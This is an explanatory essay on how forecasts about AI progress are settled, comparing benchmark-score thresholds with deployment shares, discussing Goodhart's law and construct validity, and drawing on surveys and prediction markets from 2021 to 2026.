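# Benchmark Scores, Deployment Shares and Job Losses as Ways to Settle AI Forecasts

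## What it takes to settle a forecast about AI

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement, usually with a probability, about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, how much people will use them, or how they will change work and the economy. Forecasters publish them in surveys, in tournaments and on prediction markets. To find out who forecasts well, we need to know which forecasts came true, and with AI this is often hard to tell. For example, two honest observers in 2030 could disagree about whether the forecast "AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by 2030" had come true.

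Forecasters get around the problem by replacing what they mean with something they can count. For AI, the usual choices are a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), the share of some activity that AI carries out, and the number of jobs lost to AI. Some question writers instead combine several tests into one rule, as Metaculus does in its questions on artificial general intelligence, or let human judges decide. Every such replacement leaves out part of what the forecaster meant, and people who favor different criteria disagree mainly about how much.

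### From a prediction to a question

Suppose someone predicts that by the end of 2026 an AI system will reliably do a morning's worth of programming. A question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, comes close to this, and Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* is a play-money market that copies it. The question's rule is that the answer is YES if an AI model has a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. The only source that counts is the estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the deadline is the end of 2026. The resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies the rule, in this case Metaculus, whose decision also settles the Manifold market. The resolution criterion is the written rule that fixes which observation settles the forecast, and how.

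An AI system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a statistical model predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, runs the AI system on the tasks, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

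The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists estimated the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The median estimate was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among the general public. The longest measured horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That measurement is enough to settle the three-hour question as YES without anyone having to decide what "reliably" or "a morning's worth" means.

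Much of the work of writing a criterion goes into edge cases. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* concerns a benchmark of 500 software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. Under its rules, the source is AI Digest, which ran a 2025 forecasting survey on AI progress, and a score exactly on a boundary counts in the higher bracket. A system qualifies only if it works within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over the humans who set the baseline. This restriction matters because the score can change with the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it in a loop.

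Someone then has to decide how each forecast resolves. For the AI Digest survey, Eli Lifland was in charge of those decisions and of choosing the scoring method. He wrote in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason.

Even a careful resolver depends on the source, and a benchmark has no score for a model until someone runs it. One question in the survey was about the best score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems on which 0 stands for the starting code and 1 for a baseline set by human experts. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the median forecast of 1.1 was close to the official result of 1.13. But that result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks it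 plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had run them.

Sometimes the source stops providing the information needed to settle a question, and the resolver has to annul it, or close it without a scored answer. The same survey had a question on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories, so there was no longer a level to look up. One commenter on the three-hour market said the bet to make was "n/a" because METR might not keep reporting the number.

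*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often forecasting questions have to be annulled because they cannot be settled. It describes a system that adds precise criteria to "proto-questions", whose general intent is clear but whose wording is too loose to settle. The system refined 14,073 proto-questions and kept 1,499 after filtering. A human expert checked 100 of those and found three that still had to be annulled because of their data sources. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the admissible sources did not publish the figures for the other two. The estimated annulment rate for the whole set is about 4%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

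### Target and indicator

The target is the capability or event the forecaster has in mind. The indicator is the measurable quantity that stands in for it. In the example, the target is an AI that can take over a morning's programming, and the indicator is METR's 80% time horizon.

Even when the resolver applies a clear rule correctly, the indicator can give the wrong answer about the target, which is what the forecaster cares about. In a false positive, the indicator reaches its threshold but the target has not arrived. For example, a model might clear three hours on METR's tasks while programmers at an ordinary firm still have to redo half of what it produces. In a false negative, the target arrives but the question closes as NO. This could happen if a developer had a fully capable model running in its own offices but METR produced no estimate for it before the deadline.

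### Rigor against relevance

Forecasting researchers faced this problem long before benchmarks for language models existed. In a master class for Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments made superforecasters known, described what a second generation of tournaments might look like. Accuracy would still matter, he said, but organizers would also have to consider the probative value of their questions, meaning whether the answers could change minds on the larger issue.

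*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a "rigor-relevance trade-off" in choosing forecasting questions. A question is rigorous if an objective record can settle it, and relevant if it bears on what people have to decide. The most relevant questions about a long-run danger may take decades to resolve, while the relevance of short-run questions is debatable. The paper therefore proposes a portfolio that includes both easily resolved questions of uncertain relevance and more relevant questions that are harder to resolve.

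They also suggest two ways to narrow the gap. One is to use clusters of early-warning indicators. For a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040, experts looked for indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with each other, so that each adds new information. The other is Reciprocal Scoring, in which organizers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and each team predicts the other's median judgment. This gives feedback within days on questions that no record will settle for decades. Its obvious weakness, which its proponents admit, is that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

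Their own illustration shows how hard the gap is to close. It is a conditional tree, a diagram that links an event in the near future to outcomes further off, and the first branch reads "AI is strong at software engineering (scores>70% on APPS dataset) by 2030". APPS is a collection of programming exercises. In the tree's invented numbers, annual global economic growth above 15% by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI passes that mark and a 10% chance if it does not. Strength at software engineering might plausibly affect the economy that much, but a score of 71% on a set of exercises has no such effect by itself. The branch is relevant only because it mentions strength at software engineering, and rigorous only because it sets a threshold on APPS, so the reader has to take the link between the two on trust. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, later tried the method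 on the debate over AI risk, with attention to how informative each question is.

The trade-off doesn't always hold. Someone who wants to know how much money AI companies will make can ask about revenue, an indicator that is almost identical to the target. The problem is worst for words like "capable", "automated" and "human-level", which are common in forecasts about AI. It also discourages people from using forecasts. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists relevance as one of two obstacles to wide adoption, because decision-makers cannot always tell whether a rigorous question is connected to the choice they face.

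### Construct validity

The APPS parenthesis assumes what psychologists who design tests call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named after. A test can give the same result every time and still lack it. A spelling test, for example, is a repeatable but poor measure of intelligence.

The time horizon, for example, is easy to misread because of its name. A four-hour horizon means that a model can replace four hours of serial human labor at a 50% success rate, according to a note on the metric's limitations by one of its main researchers (METR, 2026). Many people think it means that the model can work alone for four hours, but models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise, according to the note, and many readers draw conclusions from them that the evidence does not fully support.

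Test results may also lack external validity, meaning that they may not carry over to other settings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, says that METR's tasks do not perfectly represent the ordinary work of researchers and software engineers, and that models did much worse on "messier," less structured tasks. Epoch AI has the same reservation about RE-Bench, which is meant to gauge how far AI can automate AI research. Its problems are clean, give quick feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score does not imply that AI research is ready for automation.

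### Goodhart's law

An indicator may track its target well when a question opens and badly by the time it closes. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (There, "target" means whatever people aim at, which in a forecast would be the indicator.)

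In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. They start with someone who has a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so acts on M.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, picking the highest M favors lucky errors as well as high G, so G will on average be lower than M suggests. When ability and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a model that scores ten points above average is on average only five points above average in ability. Frontier models spent 2025 moving through time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks, so a few lucky successes could put a model on top. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats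 it as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount for it with Bayes' rule. Both are right, because discounting corrects the estimate but does not remove the noise.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relation between a measure and what it is meant to track holds in the middle of the scale but fails at the far end. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In AI, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a question with a threshold of 40 hours would depend on a range those tasks do not cover.

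*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises a proxy by some means other than improving what it is supposed to measure. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking raises their marks and weakens the link between marks and learning. A developer who trains a model on thousands of exercises in one benchmark's format may likewise raise its score and weaken the link between score and ability.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second party with its own aims tries to influence the measure because others rely on it. A company that wants customers has a reason to tune its models for the test that customers read about. Epoch AI mentions that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise that score.

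Developers put pressure on a benchmark, and would do so even if no one made forecasts about it. Forecasters add no pressure by watching it, but a question writer can unknowingly make the problem worse. A rule that uses the best score by any AI system selects the highest result from dozens of models, scaffolds and repeated runs. This selection introduces the regressional effect, so the top score tends to overstate the ability of the system that achieved it.

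El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as the measure is pushed higher. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur, and long tails favor the strong form. Even the weak form is enough to spoil a forecasting question, because a rising score would then give no information about the target.

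### How much a YES or a NO is worth

Probability theory can express the gap between an indicator and its target exactly. Suppose a forecaster gives the target a probability of 0.30 and can choose between two indicators. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

One indicator is a benchmark threshold, a stated score on a stated test. If AI reaches the target, some system will very probably have reached that score (a probability of 0.9), but a system may also reach it if AI falls short of the target (0.4). The other indicator is a deployment share, the fraction of some activity that people do with AI or leave to it. Firms adopt new tools slowly, so the share may miss its threshold even if AI reaches the target (a 0.4 chance of meeting it). Firms also seldom hand over work to systems that cannot do it, so the share is unlikely to reach its threshold if AI falls short of the target (0.05).

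In an example with 100 possible futures, AI reaches the target in 30. The benchmark question ends in YES in 27 of those 30 and in 28 of the other 70. That makes 55 YES futures, so the correct forecast for the question is 55%. AI reaches the target in 27 of the 55 YES futures (49%) and in 3 of the 45 NO futures (7%). The right-hand column shows the results of the same count for the deployment share.

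| | Benchmark threshold | Deployment share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of YES if AI reaches the target | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Chance of YES if it does not | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Correct forecast for the question | 55% | 15.5% |
| Belief in the target after a YES | 49% | 77% |
| Belief in the target after a NO | 7% | 21% |

In general, let p be the probability of the target, a the chance of a YES if AI reaches it, and b the chance of a YES if it does not. Then:

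P(YES) = pa + (1 − p)b

P(target, given YES) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

P(target, given NO) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The ratio a/b measures how informative a YES is, and it is 2.25 for the benchmark and 8 for the deployment share. For a NO, the ratio is (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is about 0.17 for the benchmark and 0.63 for the deployment share. An answer with a ratio of 1 would carry no information. The benchmark is therefore better for ruling the target out, and the deployment share is better for confirming it. The probability of each answer also matters. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be strong evidence of a coming catastrophe, but is so improbable that a question about it would almost never yield useful information. The deployment share has a milder version of this problem, since the probability of its informative answer, YES, is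 less than one in six.

The same arithmetic shows why Karger and colleagues favor clusters of indicators. If the two indicators err independently, a YES on both raises the forecaster's probability for the target to 89%, and a NO on both lowers it to about 4%. A YES on the benchmark and a NO on deployment gives 38%, barely above the forecaster's starting probability.

It also quantifies the effect of Goodhart's law. Suppose developers train so hard for the benchmark that the chance of a YES without the target rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The correct forecast for the question then rises 21 points, from 55% to 76%, even though the target is no more likely than before. A YES now raises belief in the target only to 36%.

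Converting a forecast of the indicator into a forecast of the target therefore requires values for a and b. Two people can both give the benchmark question 55% and still give the target very different chances. With the numbers above, 55% implies a 30% chance of the target. Someone who thinks a system would hardly ever reach the score if the target were not met, and so sets b at 0.1, must give the target a 56% chance.

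Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. It says a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward such a system. The AI Digest survey could not settle that disagreement. Its participants were about right on benchmark scores, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project said this would "naively indicate" that the world was roughly on track for 2030. However, the participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

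## The case for benchmark-score thresholds

A benchmark threshold turns a forecast into a question about a single number, such as whether any AI system will score at least 90% on a given test by a given date. The main argument for such questions is that they are easy to settle. Developers publish scores when they announce a model, groups like Epoch AI run many of the same tests, and anyone can look up the results.

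New scores also come often. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as a set of 48 mathematics problems, the hardest in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% for that model. People whose forecasts for this test were wrong soon found out. Checking can also require few resources. When Epoch AI's software kept timing out on GPT-5.2 Pro, its staff ran the whole test by hand on the ChatGPT website.

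A score also depends almost entirely on the AI system. How many firms use AI or how many people lose work to it depends on prices, laws and the economy as well as on what AI can do. Someone who wants to know whether AI can solve hard mathematics problems would not want a recession to affect the answer.

Forecasts about tasks described in ordinary words are harder to settle. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, made predictions about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She reviewed them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), with help from two AI models. One task was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. That was easy to judge because several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42. Another was to organize a child's birthday party for about 20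 guests. The two models disagreed about whether AI could already do it, and Cotra called the answer unclear. But she notes that choosing tasks that are easy to specify has a drawback, because they also tend to be easier for AI.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best score was then 6.9%.

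*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, forecasters expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters did better on the two benchmarks that involved images and video, and on one of those AI improved a little more slowly than they expected.

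Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecaster could claim to be, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well or slightly better, while the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt himself says that two questions are not much to go on, but supporters of benchmarks can fairly point out that, after being wrong about MATH in 2021, he had a chance to do better within a year.

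The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, including four on AI benchmarks and competitions. The percentages in the table below are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, is a reading test with long passages.

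| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. On each question, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Even QuALITY, where the ratio is smallest, favors the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by more than two to one. Raising the odds on the experts' view by the product of all four ratios, about 65, would be far too much, because better language models led to all four results and the questions are therefore not independent.

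The superforecasters' trouble was specific to AI. Over all 38 questions, they and the experts were almost equally accurate. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat simple algorithms that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

### The survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, which had 421 participants. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so some rows in the table have two starting values. Besides RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the benchmarks were Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions), OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document) and the original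 FrontierMath, before Epoch AI added Tier 4.

| Question | At the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
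| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The last column covers participants who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain the result over many questions. The share was well below 80% only for Cybench and revenue.

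Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen participants gave and found two likely explanations for the low Cybench forecasts. Some participants had argued that the tasks were hard without extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at cyberattacks would bring the companies more scrutiny. The companies reported high scores anyway, but the worry was reasonable, and it applies to any test whose results could embarrass a developer.

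The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting value, an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, which is another point in favor of benchmarks.

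Cotra, who came third, made the same kind of error. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted overly high scores on nearly every benchmark and revenue of only about $17 billion. The conventional view is that people do the opposite, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI will be. She felt she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years.

### The survey for 2026

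AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up coding, and public opinion. All concern the end of the year, so none is final in early December. One is about the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, and Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. In spring 2026, with GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%, traders thought a score between 60% and 70% was most likely and gave a 4% chance to 90% or more.

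GPT-6 Astra's 98% is well inside that top range. Because the question is about the year's highest score, the answer can fall below 90% only if the resolver adjusts or disqualifies the result. Traders had seen the record double in a few months but did not expect it to more than double again. Good forecasts for 2025 did not guarantee good ones for 2026, but the question showed clearly that nearly everyone had been too cautious, which is the kind of clear result its supporters want.

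Another question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The top score in December 2025 was 154. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, the most likely range was 170 to 175, at 29%. If Epoch AI changes the scale before then, the resolver can adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

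### What a threshold must specify

A phrase like "90% on FrontierMath" is imprecise, partly because it leaves open which problems count. A Manifold question about 80% on FrontierMath counted only the original benchmark, and its creator later had to clarify that this meant Tiers 1–3 and not Tier 4. The problems can also change. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, leaving 41, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It also corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. Under the survey's rules, a new version of Tier 4 replaces the old one if it has "comparable difficulty", which somebody has to judge.

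OSWorld is even less stable. An update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of them use live data from the web. A result may also leave out part of a test. The 82% on Cybench came from Anthropic, which ran 39 of the 40 tasks and solved 32. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower the score to 80%, so whether it met a threshold of 81% would depend on how the rule treated that task.

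**Who runs the test** can matter more than any of this. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the best score in Epoch AI's own runs was 18.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, let the model do more computation, or run a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). A question about reaching 20% would have resolved YES on OpenAI's number and NO on Epoch AI's. The survey for 2025 mixed the two sources, taking its 24% starting value for FrontierMath from OpenAI and the final 40.7% from Epoch AI.

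OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. So far, its models have not done better on those 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private, though the difference is not statistically significant. A cautious question writer could still count only the 20 private problems, but each would then be worth five percentage points.

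**The number of attempts** needs a rule because models do not solve the same problems every time. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, or 13%, but not the same six. Across both runs it solved eight, or 17%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. With ten attempts, GPT-5.4 matched the 38% that the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro scored in one. The survey's rules exclude scores that come from automatically grading several answers and keeping the best, because mathematicians have to settle on one answer.

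People disagreed about whether MATH scores achieved with tools should count. The best score that counted in June 2023 was 69.6%. Soon afterward, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, and a reader asked Steinhardt whether such results counted, since the text of the Metaculus question didn't exclude them. Someone involved in collecting the human scores for MATH replied that the problems assume no calculator. With one, a model can solve many of them by trying a thousand possibilities, which no longer tests problem-solving. That is a good reason to exclude code, but forecasters need to know about the exclusion before they predict.

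There are also good reasons to allow tools. FrontierMath allows models to search the web because mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Anyone writing a forecasting question has to decide whether to treat that kind of help as cheating or as a normal part of research.

**Spending** needs a limit because a developer can often raise a system's score by using more computation. Under the 2026 survey's rules, an AI system's computation may cost no more than the wages of people doing the same task equally well. Suppose a test has ten problems that would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 to have people solve, and an AI system solves six of them. The six cheapest cost $2,100 in total. Each of the four unsolved problems adds $600, the cost of the most expensive of those six,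 for another $2,400. The system's budget for the whole test is then $4,500.

Cotra doubts that the exact budget usually matters. In her view, AI either cannot do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than people. That may be true for most thresholds, but not for those close to what the best systems can do.

The deadline is usually clear, but it is often unclear what must happen before it. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the 2022 forecasts resolved. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked far better. In the 2026 survey, the resolver decides whether to count a model released during the year but tested after the year ended.

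Unreleased models are a related problem, since they can score higher than any published result. One forecaster told Steinhardt that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A rule that counts only published scores avoids guesses about companies' private models. It should also specify whether a company's announcement is enough or whether outsiders must be able to use the model. OpenAI's announcement of o3, for example, changed the survey's starting scores months before the model's public release.

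### How wording can decide the answer

A recent benchmark shows how much the rule on attempts alone can change scores. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 problems that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose problems that at least one model had gotten wrong in earlier trials, so the scores do not describe everyday use. The problems come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every problem six times.

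The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculate a much stricter score, family pass^4, which is the chance that a model solves all four variants in a family on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. For each variant, they find the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, that chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. It is 1 if all six are correct, one third if five are, and one fifteenth if four are. They multiply the chances for the four variants to get the family's score. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family therefore gets 96% on pass@1 and 33% on family pass^4.

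| Model | Single attempt (pass@1) | All 16 attempts correct (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 85.8% |

A question on whether Google's Gemini 4 models can score 90% on this test would resolve YES if single attempts count and NO if the model has to be consistent. The same goes for a question about the average of these five models. A question on whether any model can score 90% would resolve YES either way, but only because of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose strict score has a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 97%.

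That YES also depends on how much computation the model uses. On its low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra still gets 94.9% on single attempts, but its strict score drops to 74.3%. A threshold also needs a rule for refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, and counting those as failures lowers its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Someone who wants to know whether AI can ever do a task may reasonably make these choices differently from someone who wants to rely on it every day.

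### Agreeing on scores and disagreeing about AI

A careful rule can settle who was right about a benchmark score, but people may have disagreed about something else. The survey for 2025 could not settle when human-level AI will arrive, and the 2022 tournament could not settle how great the long-run risks to humanity are. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various long-run catastrophes were, so it gave little reason to trust one side's view of those risks over the other's.

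People can agree on future scores and still disagree about what those scores imply, as Epoch AI pointed out about Lifland and Erdil. Someone with Erdil's views could have predicted all five benchmark results exactly and had no reason to change his mind. Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predicted, but more useful only as fast as skeptics predicted. Epoch AI finds that the survey largely supports him, with the possible exception of revenue, which grew faster than either side expected.

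## The case for measuring AI's share of real activity

Patel thinks models can become more impressive without becoming much more useful. If so, forecasters who care about usefulness might do better to measure it directly. Deployment shares do this by measuring AI's share of real activities, such as office work or taxi rides.

The main argument for deployment shares is that people pay for and rely on what works. Researchers write a benchmark's tasks in advance and usually pick ones with answers that are easy to check. A driverless taxi in San Francisco on a wet Friday night faces conditions that no laboratory chose, and a passenger who has a bad ride can go back to human drivers. A deployment share adds up millions of such choices by paying customers. It also depends on price and on how well a tool fits the rest of a job, which most benchmarks ignore.

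People seldom keep paying for things that don't work, so a high share that lasts is strong evidence that AI can do the work, especially where mistakes are expensive. But to measure the share, someone has to decide what to count and what to divide it by.

### Work hours

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts about once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them what percentage of US work hours will be assisted by generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The median expert answered 4% for the end of 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a market on the same question. Experts disagreed a lot about 2030; a quarter said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

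The data come from a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. As the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* explains, workers report how much they used generative AI in the previous week or month. Researchers convert the answers into hours of AI use, then divide by all the hours that respondents worked, including those of people who never use AI.

Converting the answers into hours gives only a rough estimate. For November 2024 the range is 1.6% to 6.6%, and LEAP's organizers use the midpoint, 4.1%. But the forecasters were instead shown a baseline of 2% for September 2024, which the organizers had taken from an earlier draft of the research. An expert who answered 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore predicting that the share would double in 15 months. Against the revised baseline, the same answer means almost no change. A forecast of 18% in 2030 is nine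 times the old baseline but only a little over four times the new one.

LEAP's rules cover some problems with the source. If a study gives a range, the resolver takes the average. If the researchers stop publishing, the Forecasting Research Institute picks a similar study, and if there is none, the panelists estimate the answer. These rules don't help when a baseline changes after people have made their forecasts.

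The newest estimate is that generative AI was used in 5.3% of all working hours in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results. That month, 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for work. If these users work average hours, they spend about 13% of their working time using it, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week.

The share was higher three months earlier. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported 6.3% of work hours and 45.2% of workers for May. Summer holidays might explain the drop, but in 2024 the researchers found about the same level of use in August as in November. A question with a threshold of 6% would have resolved YES on the May survey and NO on the August one. An average over several surveys would be safer to bet on.

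The measure can also fall when AI becomes good enough to work alone, because it counts only human hours. Suppose an office's staff work 100 hours a week and use AI for 10 of them, so the share is 10%. If AI then takes over those tasks completely, with nobody supervising, the staff work 90 hours without AI and the share drops to zero. Someone who had bet on rapid automation would lose under this measure, even though their forecast was right about the office.

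### Firms

The US Census Bureau measures the share of firms with employees that used AI in the past two weeks. Every two weeks, it sends a survey to 200,000 businesses out of a sample of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Until the fall of 2025 the question was whether the business had used AI in "producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* criticizes this wording for being unclear about how a software company should answer and for leaving out work such as finance and customer service. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". The measured share rose at once from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

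Suppose someone had asked in the summer of 2025 whether at least 15% of US firms would use AI by the end of the year, "according to the Census Bureau". The answer would have been NO under the survey's old wording and YES under the new one, and the question would not have specified which to use.

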